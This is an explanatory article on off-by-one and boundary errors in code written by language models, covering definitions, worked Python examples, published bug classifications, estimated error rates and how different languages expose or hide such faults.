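# Off-by-one and boundary errors in code written by language models: how often they occur and why they escape detection

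## What off-by-one and boundary errors are

An off-by-one error is a mistake in a program in which a count, an index or a limit differs by one from what it should be. For example, a loop might stop one step early, or a comparison might leave out a limit it should include. This kind of mistake is much older than computers (the Roman architect Vitruvius described a form of it). Programmers have always made it, and so do large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge collections of text and code and can write programs from a description in ordinary English. Their programs usually read well and run, and some pass their tests even though they are wrong at a single value.

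MITRE's *CWE-193*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines an off-by-one error as a maximum or minimum value that is 1 more or 1 less than the correct one. It lists the error as arising during implementation, when someone writes the code. It also distinguishes the error from a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory, because an off-by-one error can also produce a wrong condition or a comparison that covers only part of the data.

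A fault is a mistake in the program text, not the wrong behaviour it causes. A boundary error is a fault that causes wrong behaviour at or next to the edge of a range of inputs, and many off-by-one errors are boundary errors. A corner case is an unusual but permitted input, such as an empty list, zero or the largest allowed number.

### Posts, gaps and numbering from zero

A straight fence that is 30 feet long and has a post every 3 feet has 10 sections and 11 posts, because there is a post at each end. Many people divide 30 by 3 and answer that it has 10 posts. Adding one to the number of sections doesn't work for every fence, though. A closed ring has as many posts as sections, and a fence attached to a wall at each end has one post fewer than it has sections. The person counting has to work out each time which things to count and what happens at the ends.

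A program that handles a range of items can miscount it by one. Items 3 through 7 are five items, although 7 minus 3 is 4. Many languages, including C, Java and Python, number the first item 0, so a list of five items has indexes 0 to 4, and index 5 is out of bounds. One of MITRE's examples has a 60-element array and a loop that continues while `i <= 60`. The loop runs 61 times, and the last pass can write past the end of the array. Changing `<=` to `<` fixes the error.

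Programmers reduce this trouble with ranges that include their start and exclude their end. In Python, `range(0, 5)` produces 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The classic defence of the convention is a short note by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1982), *Why numbering should start at zero*. Dijkstra compared four ways to write the numbers 2 to 12:

- 2 ≤ i < 13
- 1 < i ≤ 12
- 2 ≤ i ≤ 12
- 1 < i < 13

In the top two, the difference between the bounds equals the number of items, 11, and neighbouring ranges share a bound. Dijkstra chose between them by considering ranges that begin at zero. Excluding the start would make the lower bound −1, and including the end would make the upper bound −1 when the range is empty. That leaves 2 ≤ i < 13, which includes the start and excludes the end. Under this convention, N items numbered from zero have the range 0 ≤ i < N, which is simpler than the 1 ≤ i < N+1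 needed when numbering from one.

Dijkstra also cited experience with Mesa, a language from the research centre Xerox PARC. Mesa had a notation for all four conventions, and the other three caused so many mistakes that programmers were strongly advised to avoid them. His note gives no counts, and he offered the evidence only "for what it is worth". The convention also differs from ordinary speech. "Pages 3 to 7" includes page 7, but a half-open range excludes its upper bound, so a programmer converting the phrase must add one to the last page number.

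### Two small programs

Two short Python functions serve as examples throughout. `ships_free(total)` should return true if an order qualifies for a shop's free shipping, which applies to orders of 50 or more. `windows(a, k)` should list every run of `k` consecutive items in the list `a`. Both versions below are faulty.

```
def ships_free(total):
    if total > 50:               # should be total >= 50
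        return True
    return False

def windows(a, k):
    runs = []
    for i in range(len(a) - k):  # should be len(a) - k + 1
        runs.append(a[i:i + k])
    return runs
```

The faulty `ships_free` is wrong only for an order of 50. It correctly returns false for 49 and true for 51. The faulty `windows`, by contrast, drops the last run for every list and every `k` from 1 up to the length of the list. Given the five letters A to E and a `k` of 2, it returns AB, BC and CD but leaves out DE. As in the fence example, there are five letters but only four places where a pair can start, and the programmer has subtracted one too many. When `k` equals the length of the list, the function returns nothing. The correct and faulty versions agree only when `k` is larger than the list, since neither returns a run.

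Both are off-by-one errors. The one in `ships_free` is also a boundary error, because it shows only for orders at the edge of the free-shipping range. `windows` misses the run at the end of the list, but almost any input reveals the error.

An input triggers a fault if the faulty program behaves differently on it from the correct program. The difficulty of a fault is the share of tests in a given set that do not trigger it, from 0 (all of them trigger it) to 1 (none does). With one test for each whole order value from 0 to 100, only one of the 101 tests triggers the fault in `ships_free`, so its difficulty is about 0.99. With lists of one to ten items and every `k` that fits, all the tests trigger the fault in `windows`, so its difficulty is 0. The two repairs are about the same size, one character in `ships_free` and two in `windows`, so how small a fault looks is a poor guide to how hard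 it is to find. Difficulty also depends on which tests are in the set. With only the tests 49, 50 and 51, the difficulty of the `ships_free` fault falls to about 0.67.

### A real case: Gson

Gson, Google's Java library for reading and writing JSON, once contained the comparison `toFind.length() < limit` where it needed `<=`. Sellik, van Paridon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Off-By-One Mistakes*, use this bug as their opening example of the kind of mistake they trained a neural network to detect.

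The comparison is in a function that searches forward through text for a given string, such as the `*/` that closes a comment. Before each attempt, the function checks that enough loaded characters remain. With `<`, this check fails when the string would end exactly on the last loaded character, even though the string fits. Gson's current source has the corrected `<=`, and it also shows what `<` would do there. After a failed check, the program tries to load more text. If the document continues, this succeeds and the search proceeds normally. If the closing `*/` is at the very end of the document, there is no more text to load, and the library reports a complete comment as unterminated. A developer could parse many commented files with that code and never see the fault.

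Sellik and colleagues give two reasons why such mistakes are hard to find by inspection. The result is "merely off by one", so it isn't always obviously wrong, and the correct operator usually depends heavily on the surrounding code. For example, the line `total > 50` doesn't look suspicious in itself, because it is correct for a shop that ships orders *over* 50 free.

### Telling them apart from other mistakes

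A program with an off-by-one or boundary error uses a suitable method for the right task but handles a limit incorrectly. Such an error can be fixed by changing a comparison, shifting a count by one or adding a check for one edge value, whereas other mistakes need larger changes.

In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) sorted 333 faulty Python functions written by three early code models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. Their examples show how other bugs differ from boundary errors. One task was to convert a number to a string using a given alphabet, much as one converts a number to binary with the digits 0 and 1. PanGu-Coder's function returned the single alphabet entry at the position given by the number, a misreading of the task that changing the limits would not fix. For another task, Codex wrote a function whose only working line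 called `find_path_to_glob`, a nonexistent helper that the model had made up. A program can also use the wrong algorithm, in which case every limit in it may be correct. For example, a program that should make change with the fewest coins may always take the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it makes 6 as 4 + 1 + 1 instead of 3 + 3.

Misreading a task can produce a bug that looks like a boundary error. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024), a study of 5,072 bugs from seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude-3, classifies one such case under misunderstanding and logic errors, which seems right. The task was to join a tuple of positive integers into one number, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes 123. The generated code multiplied the running result by ten and added the next integer, which works only if every integer after the first has a single digit.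 For (1, 10) it returns 20 instead of 110. The failures start at 10, but changing a limit would not fix them, because the code treats integers as digits.

Published classifications differ on what counts as a boundary error. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* has a category for incorrect boundary condition checks, which it defines as mishandling "the edges or limits of a range". The category falls under runtime bugs, which stop the program with an error message. The faulty `ships_free` and `windows` would not count because they run to the end and return a wrong answer. The paper puts missing corner-case checks that lead to a wrong answer under misunderstanding. A third heading, minor functional bugs, includes a function that looks for the list with the largest sum and fails when no sum is above zero because its running maximum starts at 0.

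Tambon and colleagues use the category "Missing Corner Case" for code that works except in some overlooked cases. This category is broader than boundary errors because it includes mistakes that don't involve a range, such as their example of a function that checks whether a name refers to the local computer but omits some of the possible names. They also let a sample have several labels, and about 38 percent of the samples had more than one. One study's figure for "boundary" faults is therefore not directly comparable with another's figure for "corner cases".

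### Three hard cases

Suppose a task asks for the numbers between 1 and 10 without saying whether to include the ends. All four of Dijkstra's conventions are possible readings, and they give ten, nine, nine or eight numbers. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) describes how a model that cannot ask has to resolve such an ambiguity implicitly and produce a single program. If the user meant a different reading, the result looks like an off-by-one error. The code may still implement the model's reading correctly, in which case the fault is in the task. But the code is at fault if something else in the task rules out that reading, such as a worked example that includes 10 when the code leaves it out. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* sensibly puts ambiguous problems in a separate class.

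A model could also ask the user for clarification. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a standard set of tasks for comparing models, lets them ask before they write the code. Its results show that models that are good at generating code are not necessarily good at clarifying what the user wants.

*What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* illustrates its boundary category with generated code that should rotate a list by `n` places. The code computes `n % length`, the remainder after dividing `n` by the length, and crashes on an empty list because the length is 0. The task never mentions empty lists, but rotating one has an obvious result, so the code should handle it. The crash is a boundary error because zero is the smallest possible length, but it is not an off-by-one error, since no count or limit in the code is off by one. If the task guaranteed at least one item, the code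 would not be wrong. The case would be less clear for a function that returns the largest item, because an empty list has none and the task would have to specify what should happen.

**Midpoint overflow.** A program can find the middle of a range by computing `(low + high) / 2`. The formula is mathematically correct, but the sum can be too large for the language's integer type. The largest 32-bit integer in Java is 2,147,483,647. If `low` is 1.5 billion and `high` is 1.6 billion, both fit, but their sum wraps around to a negative number, which makes the midpoint negative too. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids this for ranges of non-negative numbers. This is a boundary error because it appears once the sum passes the largest integer, but it is again not an off-by-one error. The limit comes from the language and isn't mentioned in the task. Python's integers grow as needed, so the same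 formula doesn't overflow there.

### How researchers judge generated code

A specification describes what a program should do. For most benchmark tasks, it is a few sentences, sometimes with examples. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the outcome with the expected result. The oracle is the part of the test that supplies the expected result, usually as a value in an assertion such as `ships_free(50) == True`. A test detects a fault only if its input triggers the fault and its oracle marks the result as wrong. A test with the input 50 and the mistaken expected value `False` triggers the fault in `ships_free` but still passes.

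Expected values often come from a reference solution, a program that researchers assume is correct and compare generated programs against. CoderEval, the benchmark used by Tambon and colleagues, takes its reference functions from real open-source projects. It replaces each original function with the generated one, runs it, and counts a crash or a different output as a failure. But the reference's correctness can be questionable. In the local-computer example, the reference accepts the machine's own network name, which isn't in the task description, but doesn't accept `::1`, a standard address for the local computer that Codex's version does accept.

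Branch coverage is the share of a program's true and false decision outcomes that a set of tests executes. Testing `ships_free` with 20 and 80 gives full branch coverage, because the two inputs reach both outcomes of its one decision, but it misses the fault. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, which testers use to see whether their tests fail on it. Changing `>=` to `>` in a correct `ships_free` produces the faulty version above. Sellik and colleagues used the same technique to make training data, altering one comparison in each of 836,380 Java methods. A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs instead of one expected value on one input. For `windows`, the rule could be that the number of runs is `len(a) - k + 1` whenever `1 <= k <= len(a)`.

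Models are usually scored by pass@1, the share of tasks they solve on the first try. A program solves a task only if it passes every test for it, so pass@1 is a coarse measure of boundary errors. If the tests for `ships_free` include an order of exactly 50 with the right expected value, the faulty function scores zero, the same as an empty one. Otherwise it counts as fully correct.

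## How often they occur in generated code

None of the main studies that classify faulty generated programs counts off-by-one errors separately. They count related errors, such as missing corner cases, wrong conditions and wrong indexes, whose shares range from about 5 percent to about 30 percent of the mistakes classified. Because these are shares of failures, the proportion of all generated programs with such an error also depends on how often the model fails. On short textbook tasks, one of the better models of 2025 failed only about one time in forty.

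### Failed programs sorted by hand

Researchers usually give models a set of tasks, collect the programs that fail the tests and have people work out what is wrong with each one. Tambon and colleagues excluded functions that depend on other code in the same project, because a short description often lacks the information needed to write them. That left 1,997 faulty Python functions, from which they drew their sample of 333, balanced across CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. Two people labelled each function independently and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on about 78 percent of the functions before any discussion, so the labelling involves a fair amount of judgement.

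Missing corner cases made up 15.27 percent of the total, second only to misread tasks (20.77 percent). Their share was 5.58 percent for CodeGen, 19.86 percent for PanGu-Coder and 23.53 percent for Codex, the strongest of the three models, where they were the largest category.

The paper describes these figures as percentages of buggy samples, but they must be shares of labels, because its ten categories add up to 100 percent even though more than a third of the samples had several labels. The figures are consistent with 491 labels in total, 75 of them for missing corner cases. If no function received the same label twice, 75 of the 333 functions, or 22.5 percent, missed a corner case. For Codex, the figures are consistent with 36 corner-case labels out of 153. If Codex supplied a third of the sample, about a third of its failed functions missed a corner case, well above the 23.53 percent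 share of labels. Codex dates from 2021, so this rate may not hold for newer models.

*Where Do Large Language Models Fail When Generating Code?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines 557 wrong solutions to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short, hand-written Python tasks. The solutions came from six models released in 2022 and 2023. The researchers debugged each program step by step and repaired it while keeping the model's approach, because a program can differ from the reference solution without being wrong. They also looked for faulty programs that had passed the tests, which makes their collection better than most for finding boundary errors.

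The classification has 13 kinds of root cause, and several could include a boundary error: a missing condition, an incorrect condition, a wrong constant and an incorrect comparison. Most of the errors involved several lines and often took substantial restructuring to fix, so a one-character error like the one in `ships_free` was not typical. However, four weaker models (InCoder, SantaCoder, CodeGen and StarCoder) produced 497 of the 557 wrong solutions, and GPT-4 produced only 18, so the finding mostly describes models that could solve about a third of the tasks at best.

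Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, tested GPT-4 and the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,268 questions in Python and Java. They discarded programs that didn't compile and used an automatic repair tool to correct those that failed with small edits. They could then identify each mistake by comparing the program with its repaired version, without having to compare two different algorithms. They also proposed six underlying causes of the mistakes and a semi-automated way to check them.

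Their 17 types of mistake include "indexing convention mismatch", the closest thing to an off-by-one category in any of these studies. The program numbers items differently from the task, usually by starting at 0 when the task starts at 1. This type made up 2.50 percent of the mistakes. Miscalculated indexes added 2.19 percent, and programs that used indexes to search too little or too much of the possible solutions added 0.78 percent, for a total of 5.47 percent. Condition errors were far more common, with 15.65 percent for conditions that didn't match the task and 14.24 percent for missing ones.

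These percentages are consistent with a total of about 640 mistakes, including 35 index errors and 191 condition errors. There could be more or fewer than 35 off-by-one errors, because some indexes may be wrong by more than one, and the condition errors include an unknown number of comparisons that use, for example, `>` instead of `>=`.

Chen and colleagues also judged how far each faulty program's algorithm departed from the one the task required. They rated 4.71 percent of the condition errors as "divergent", the furthest from the task, compared with 14.29 percent of the index errors and 71.43 percent of the errors in mathematical knowledge. So most programs with a wrong condition or index used an algorithm that was at least partly right, as one would expect of boundary errors.

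*What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* analyzes the largest set of bugs, but its category for incorrect boundary checks is hard to use here because it covers only programs that crash. The study gave seven models 1,164 Python problems. Scripts first sorted the failures by error message, which may explain why the category leaves out silent errors, and 22 experts then examined the code, with at least two checking each label. Functional bugs, where the program runs but does the wrong thing, were the most common of the three main types. They include the silent boundary errors, which the study does not count separately.

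The same study collected 140 tasks from GitHub projects started in 2024 to see whether the results held outside the benchmarks. Claude-3 did best, solving 45.7 percent, and the proportions of bug types differed from those in the benchmarks. A bug type's share measured on programming exercises therefore may not apply to project code, even for the same model.

### One fault, several categories

These figures can't be meaningfully averaged because the same fault would fall into different categories in different studies. The table shows where small faults would fall under three of the classifications. The placements are judgements based on the category names and definitions, except for the incorrect condition in the last row, which is Wang and colleagues' own example.

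| Fault | Tambon and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total > 50` for `total >= 50` | Missing corner case | Incorrect condition or comparison | Condition doesn't match the task |
| `total >= 51` for `total >= 50` | Missing corner case | Wrong constant | Condition doesn't match the task |
| `len(a) - k` for `len(a) - k + 1` | No obvious place | Incorrect arithmetic | Miscalculated index |
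| Zero not handled when converting a number to another base | Missing corner case | Incorrect condition | Missing condition |

The programs in the top two rows behave identically if orders are whole numbers. Neither gives free shipping to an order of exactly 50, yet under Wang and colleagues' scheme one would count as a faulty condition and the other as a wrong constant. The fault in `windows` doesn't fit well into any category in Tambon and colleagues' scheme, because it shows on almost every input and so isn't a missed corner case.

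The last row comes from a HumanEval task to write a number in another base. GPT-3.5's program repeats a division while `x > 0`. If `x` starts at 0, the loop never runs and the program returns an empty string instead of "0". InCoder's program for the same task also returns an empty string for zero, but Wang and colleagues use it to illustrate incorrect arithmetic, because it divides with `/` where it needs the whole-number division `//`. A count of condition errors alone would therefore include GPT-3.5's boundary error but miss InCoder's.

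The same mistake can also be a runtime error in one language and a wrong answer in another. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark that compares generated code in several languages, found more overflow crashes in Rust than in the others. In debug mode, a Rust program stops when a standard integer overflows, while C and Java programs usually continue with a wrong number. Off-by-one errors also fall into both categories. One of the benchmark's examples of a runtime error is a program with an index off by one, whereas the off-by-one error in `windows` produces no error message.

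Reviews that combine many studies get around this by using broader categories, which lose the detail needed here. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), which draws on 114 papers, has a class of "logical errors" for code that compiles but gives unexpected results. That class would include both the faulty `ships_free` and a program that uses the wrong algorithm to make change. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), which covers 72 studies, offers another overall classification, but shared categories can't supply counts that the original studies never made.

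Competitive programming sites automatically sort failures into broad verdicts such as "wrong answer". *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) reports that 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failures were wrong answers, as were 80 of the 115 failures by a Claude model. Almost none ran out of time. The paper attributes the wrong answers to faulty mathematics or mishandled edge cases, but the verdict doesn't separate the two. A boundary error that doesn't crash the program will usually be counted as a wrong answer.

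The studies also count different things. Tambon and colleagues' percentages are shares of labels, Chen and colleagues' are shares of mistakes, and other work counts failed programs or failed tasks. A program with a misread task and a missing corner case counts once in some totals and twice in others.

### From a share of failures to a rate

Even a perfectly consistent set of categories would leave a problem with the denominator. A user who asks a model for a program wants to know how likely it is to contain a boundary error. The studies instead start with programs that have already failed. To get from one to the other, multiply the share by the failure rate:

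programs with a boundary error = programs that fail × share of failed programs with a boundary error

Boundary errors can make up a larger share of one model's failures than another's and still occur in fewer of its programs. For example, if model A fails 40 percent of its tasks and 10 percent of those failures contain a boundary error, then 4 percent of its programs have one. If model B fails 10 percent of the same tasks and 24 percent of those failures contain a boundary error, then only 2.4 percent of its programs have one.

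This is likely to happen whenever models improve faster at other things. A model that stops writing broken syntax and inventing functions fails less often, and the remaining kinds of error make up a larger share of its failures. Tambon and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with a corner-case share about four times as large for Codex as for CodeGen. They cannot show which model missed corner cases more often, because the sample was deliberately balanced and so does not reflect how often each model failed.

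Wang and colleagues' failure counts allow a rough comparison of how often two models write boundary errors. InCoder got 144 of the 164 tasks wrong and GPT-4 got 18 wrong, so their rates could be equal only if boundary errors were eight times as common among GPT-4's failures as among InCoder's. If more than an eighth of InCoder's failures were boundary errors, GPT-4's rate would be lower even if all 18 of its failures were boundary errors.

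Chen and colleagues' figures allow an estimate of the error rate. Two models each answered 2,268 questions, which gives 4,536 programs if each model's answer to a question counts once. The 35 index mistakes then come to about 0.8 per 100 programs, and the 191 condition errors to about 4.2 per 100. The rate of off-by-one errors that the tests exposed was probably between a fraction of 1 percent and a few percent for these two models on short exercises. The true rate would be higher, because most of the questions came from a benchmark with an average of three tests each, and the people sorting the errors saw only programs that failed a test.

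The rate of boundary errors depends on the tasks as much as on the model. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) reports that seven models got 84 to 89 percent of the tasks right on ClassEval, a synthetic benchmark in which the model writes a whole class (a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it). On classes from real projects, models got only 24 to 35 percent right. If boundary errors made up 10 percent of failures in both settings, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would occur in 1.1 to 1.6 percent of the synthetic classes and 6.5 to 7.6 percent of the real ones. The actual share probably differs between the two settings, but a rate measured on synthetic tasks could be several times too low for real projects.

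### Newer models and real projects

In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 865 tasks from four benchmarks. On the two older benchmarks, which consist of short Python exercises, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 2 of 164 tasks in HumanEval and 11 of 378 in MBPP. At most 2.4 percent of its programs for these exercises therefore contained boundary errors that the tests could expose.

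It failed much more often on the other two benchmarks, missing 54 of 175 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 109 of 148 tasks from the hard part of BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries. The same ceiling is therefore 31 percent for LiveCodeBench and 74 percent for BigCodeBench, too high to be informative.

The researchers then examined the 114 tasks that all six models failed and found mishandled edge cases in 29, or about a quarter. But 27 of those 29 were in the hard part of BigCodeBench. Of the 35 LiveCodeBench contest problems that all six failed, 31 involved a flawed or incomplete algorithm and only one involved an edge case.

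The 29 tasks are not a count of boundary errors either. In the paper's example, the program should convert files in a folder but overlooks those in subfolders, which is not a boundary error. The inspection also covered only tasks that every model failed, so it left out any task where one model made a boundary error and another got it right. Many off-by-one errors are probably isolated slips of this kind.

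Some failures in the hard part of BigCodeBench came from vague tasks with strict tests. In one task, a program had to go through the addresses in a computer network. Llama-3.3-70B's program went through every address, as the task literally asked, and passed. Claude Sonnet 4's program skipped the first and last addresses in the range, the network and broadcast addresses, which software conventionally doesn't assign to individual machines. It failed because of what looks like a textbook boundary error, although it followed an ordinary Python convention. Molzam Sharifloo and colleagues suggest that stronger models may fail some strict tests because they add reasonable assumptions like this one. If so, some boundary errors in benchmark results come from different interpretations of the task.

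For code in actual use, Bavota (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, provides a taxonomy of 87 types of quality issue. It draws on three sources:

- 914 commits (recorded changes to a project) whose messages appeared to blame AI-generated code for the problem being fixed, which the researchers inspected to remove false matches
- 299 conversations in which developers had shared code and signs of a model's mistakes
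- interviews with 20 practitioners and researchers who use AI coding tools

The taxonomy covers more than functional bugs, and its evidence comes from real development work, which benchmarks can't provide. It doesn't give an error rate, though. The collection includes a problem only if someone noticed it, fixed it and mentioned the AI in the commit message, so it omits boundary errors that nobody found or that developers fixed without mentioning the AI. It also doesn't count the AI-written changes that turned out fine.

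None of the studies cited here gives a boundary-error rate for the leading models of late 2026, and it would be a mistake to use the 2024 percentages for them. *PROBE*'s example shows that off-by-one errors still appeared in a benchmark published in July 2026, but one example can't show how often they occur. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) uses an LLM to classify errors, which avoids the work of sorting them by hand. Its categories include numeric overflow, which is sometimes a boundary error, but it has no separate category for off-by-one errors.

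### Comparisons with human-written code

Several studies compare defects in human and generated code, but they measure defects in ways that mostly miss off-by-one errors, so they provide little evidence about whether models make more of them than people do.

CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, examined 470 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from open-source projects on GitHub for its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*. AI had helped to write 320 of them, and people alone had written the other 150. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports 10.83 findings per pull request with AI and 6.45 without, a ratio of about 1.7.

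The findings range from logic errors to security problems such as passwords written into the code, so the ratio is not specific to boundary errors. It also compares findings per pull request, so if the AI-assisted ones were longer, they would have more findings even with the same number of mistakes per line. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in the result, though that alone doesn't make the figures wrong.

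*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) used a much larger collection of code and got a more mixed result. It compared human-written Python, Java and C with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The human-written Python had 429,247 defects, which was more than the Python from ChatGPT or DeepSeek-Coder but fewer than the Python from Qwen2.5-Coder.

These defects are warnings from static analysers, programs that inspect code without running it. Pylint, the one for Python, can report a class with too few methods or a variable name that hides another. More than half of the findings in the human-written Python concerned interfaces between parts of the code. In the faulty `ships_free`, Pylint would by default report the function's missing description but not the `>`.

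*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) used the analyser SonarQube to check Java code written for 4,442 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's code had the fewest issues, 19.48 per thousand lines, and code from the small open model OpenCoder-8B had the most, 32.45. All the models had a very similar mix of issue types. Counting issues per thousand lines is fairer than counting them per pull request, but these figures are no better as evidence of how often boundary errors occur.

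Studies have found both similarities and differences between models' mistakes and people's. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites earlier work in which Codex made many of the same mistakes as people, and describes Tambon and colleagues' ten bug patterns as different from human bugs. These findings are compatible because a model can make mistakes that are unusual for a person, such as inventing a helper function, as well as common human ones, such as forgetting the last item in a list.

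To compare models with people directly, researchers would have both write the same functions, test the code at every boundary, and count the boundary errors per program. Without such a comparison, there is no good basis for saying that models make off-by-one errors more or less often than people do.

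## How much damage they do

An off-by-one error can crash a program, silently return a wrong result, or corrupt memory in a way an attacker may be able to exploit. The outcome depends largely on the programming language and on what the program does with the affected value. No published study appears to grade the severity of off-by-one errors in AI-written code. The best evidence on their effects is a large count of crashes, which leaves out the silent errors.

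### Crashes, wrong results and corrupted memory

If a loop that should add up a list of 60 numbers stops one step early, it leaves out the last number and returns a wrong total with no error message. If it runs one step too far, a Java program stops with an error when it tries to read a 61st number. C doesn't check for this, so a C program usually reads whatever is in memory after the list and adds it to the total. If the loop writes to the list instead of reading from it, the C program overwrites memory that may belong to something else.

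A crash is the easiest outcome to notice, but it can still be a security problem. MITRE lists a real vulnerability that let a remote attacker crash an FTP server with an overlong command. A wrong result can also be a security problem, even when memory stays intact. In another of MITRE's cases, an off-by-one error exposed the source code of files whose four-letter extensions matched an accepted three-letter one.

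A single extra byte written by the C function `strncat`, which appends one piece of text to another, can corrupt memory. C marks the end of a text with a terminator, a byte with the value zero. `strncat(dest, src, n)` copies up to `n` characters and then adds a terminator, so it can write `n + 1` bytes. The code below is a shortened version of MITRE's example, in which `first` and `last` each have room for 20 characters.

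```
char full[40] = "";
strncat(full, first, 20);
strncat(full, last, 20);     /* should be 19 */
```

If both names fill all 20 places, their 40 characters fill `full` and the terminator goes into a 41st byte, past the end of the array. Any shorter pair of names fits, so the code works for nearly everyone. MITRE's corrected version computes the limit from the remaining space, as `sizeof(full) - strlen(full) - 1`.

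One misplaced zero can do harm because C programs usually keep an array like `full` close to the data that the processor needs to return from the current function. On some systems, the byte just after the array is part of a saved address that the calling function uses to find its own variables. Changing that byte to zero can move the address by up to 255 bytes, possibly into text supplied by an attacker. The calling function would then treat the attacker's text as its variables. Modern compilers add defences against such attacks, so the same error may only crash the program or have no visible effect.

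### The largest count of crashes

*Unreliable in Practice?* (August 2026) covers 1,651 programming-contest problems and seven models: GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and three Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote five solutions to every problem in C++, C, Java and Rust. The researchers collected 86,726 failed programs, of which 52,669 didn't compile and 34,057 stopped with an error during a test. They sorted the failures by cause.

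Only the runtime errors are relevant here, since a program with a wrong limit normally compiles. The most common was out-of-bounds access, in which a program uses an index or memory address outside the valid range. The table shows the results for the standard prompt.

| Language | Runtime errors | Out of bounds | Numeric overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 1,616 | 970 (60.0%) | 62 (3.8%) |
| C | 2,955 | 1,510 (51.1%) | 145 (4.9%) |
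| Java | 4,051 | 1,845 (45.5%) | 220 (5.4%) |
| Rust | 5,700 | 1,603 (28.1%) | 2,508 (44.0%) |

Rust had more out-of-bounds errors than C or C++, but they made up a low share of its total because it also had many overflow errors. Without the overflow errors, that share would be about 50 percent, between Java's 48 and C's 54.

Out-of-bounds errors also made up a larger share of runtime errors on harder problems, rising from 36.1 percent on the easiest to 48.3 percent on the hardest. The rate per program rose too, so other errors becoming rarer could explain only part of the increase. *PROBE*, which supplied the problems, had 796 in the easiest group and 74 in the hardest. If the counts cover one attempt for each of the five solutions, out-of-bounds errors occurred in about 1.3 percent of programs for the easiest problems and 4.9 percent for the hardest. The researchers suggest that harder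 problems need more elaborate data structures and indexing, which gives a model more chances to get a limit wrong.

In Java, out-of-bounds errors made up between 39 and 50 percent of each model's runtime errors, but their frequency varied widely. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 model made 460 of them, or about 5.6 per 100 programs, while gpt-oss-120b made 55, or about 0.7 per 100. The better model crashed much less often overall, so out-of-bounds errors still made up a similar share of its crashes.

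One of the examples is a Java program that fills an array called `dp` from left to right, using earlier entries to compute later ones. Inside the loop it reads `dp[i-2]`, the entry two places back. This works when `i` is at least 2, but when `i` is 1, the program tries to read `dp[-1]`, which doesn't exist, and Java stops it. One fix is to fill in the first two entries separately and start the loop at 2.

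Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference. In Java, out-of-bounds errors fell from 45.5 to 42.8 percent of runtime errors and numeric overflow from 5.4 to 2.6 percent, but the total number of runtime errors rose from 4,051 to 4,090.

Error messages didn't help much either. The researchers gave each model the message from its failed program and let it try again up to twice. Afterwards, 67.5 percent of the programs with an out-of-bounds error still failed to compile or crashed, 28.1 percent ran but gave wrong output, and only 4.5 percent passed all the tests. A crash became a wrong answer about six times as often as it became a correct program. For a user without good tests, a wrong answer is arguably worse than a crash, because a crash at least shows that something is wrong.

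### How the language hides or exposes a fault

Numeric overflow accounts for 44.0 percent of runtime errors in Rust and only about 4 to 5 percent in the other languages. The study's example is a Rust program that computes `d.pow(n)`, or `d` to the power `n`, without checking that the result fits. Rust's debug builds, which developers normally use while testing, stop at an overflow that C, C++ and Java usually ignore. If the wrong number then affects the output, the test records a wrong answer, which the study didn't include. The figures therefore don't show that models make overflow mistakes mainly in Rust.

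The next table shows what usually happens with two faults under each language's ordinary settings.

| Language | Reading `dp[i-2]` when `i` is 1 | Adding 1 to the largest signed integer |
|---|---|---|
| Java | Stops with an error | Continues with a negative number |
| C | Reads memory before the array and often continues | Often continues with a negative number |
| Rust, debug build | Stops at the subtraction | Stops with an error |
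| Rust, release build | Stops at the array access | Continues with a negative number |
| Python | Continues with the last entry | Gives the correct result |

Rust's array indexes can't be negative, so a debug build treats `1 - 2` as an overflow and stops before accessing the array. The `dp` mistake would probably count as out of bounds in Java and as numeric overflow in Rust. Some of the 2,508 Rust overflows may be index errors of this kind, which is another reason to interpret Rust's low out-of-bounds share cautiously.

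Python raises no error for the `dp` mistake, because `dp[-1]` is a valid way to refer to the last entry. If the array is initialized to zeros, the program may happen to get the right answer.

Automatic bounds checks take some processing time, which is one reason C leaves them out. Tony Hoare recalled in his 1980 Turing Award lecture that his team had offered customers an option to switch the checks off, and the customers unanimously refused because they knew how often indexing errors occurred in programs already in use. But a bounds check only catches indexes outside the array, so it would not help with the faulty `windows` function, which stops too early.

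### What the crash count leaves out

Most failures in the underlying benchmark were not crashes. For GPT-4.1-mini's C++ programs, *PROBE* reports wrong output in 25 percent of test runs and a runtime error in 1 percent. Both `ships_free` and `windows` would count as wrong output. *Unreliable in Practice?* excludes such failures because an error message indicates the cause more clearly. Its percentages therefore describe how generated programs crash and can't show how often a boundary error leads to a crash rather than a wrong answer.

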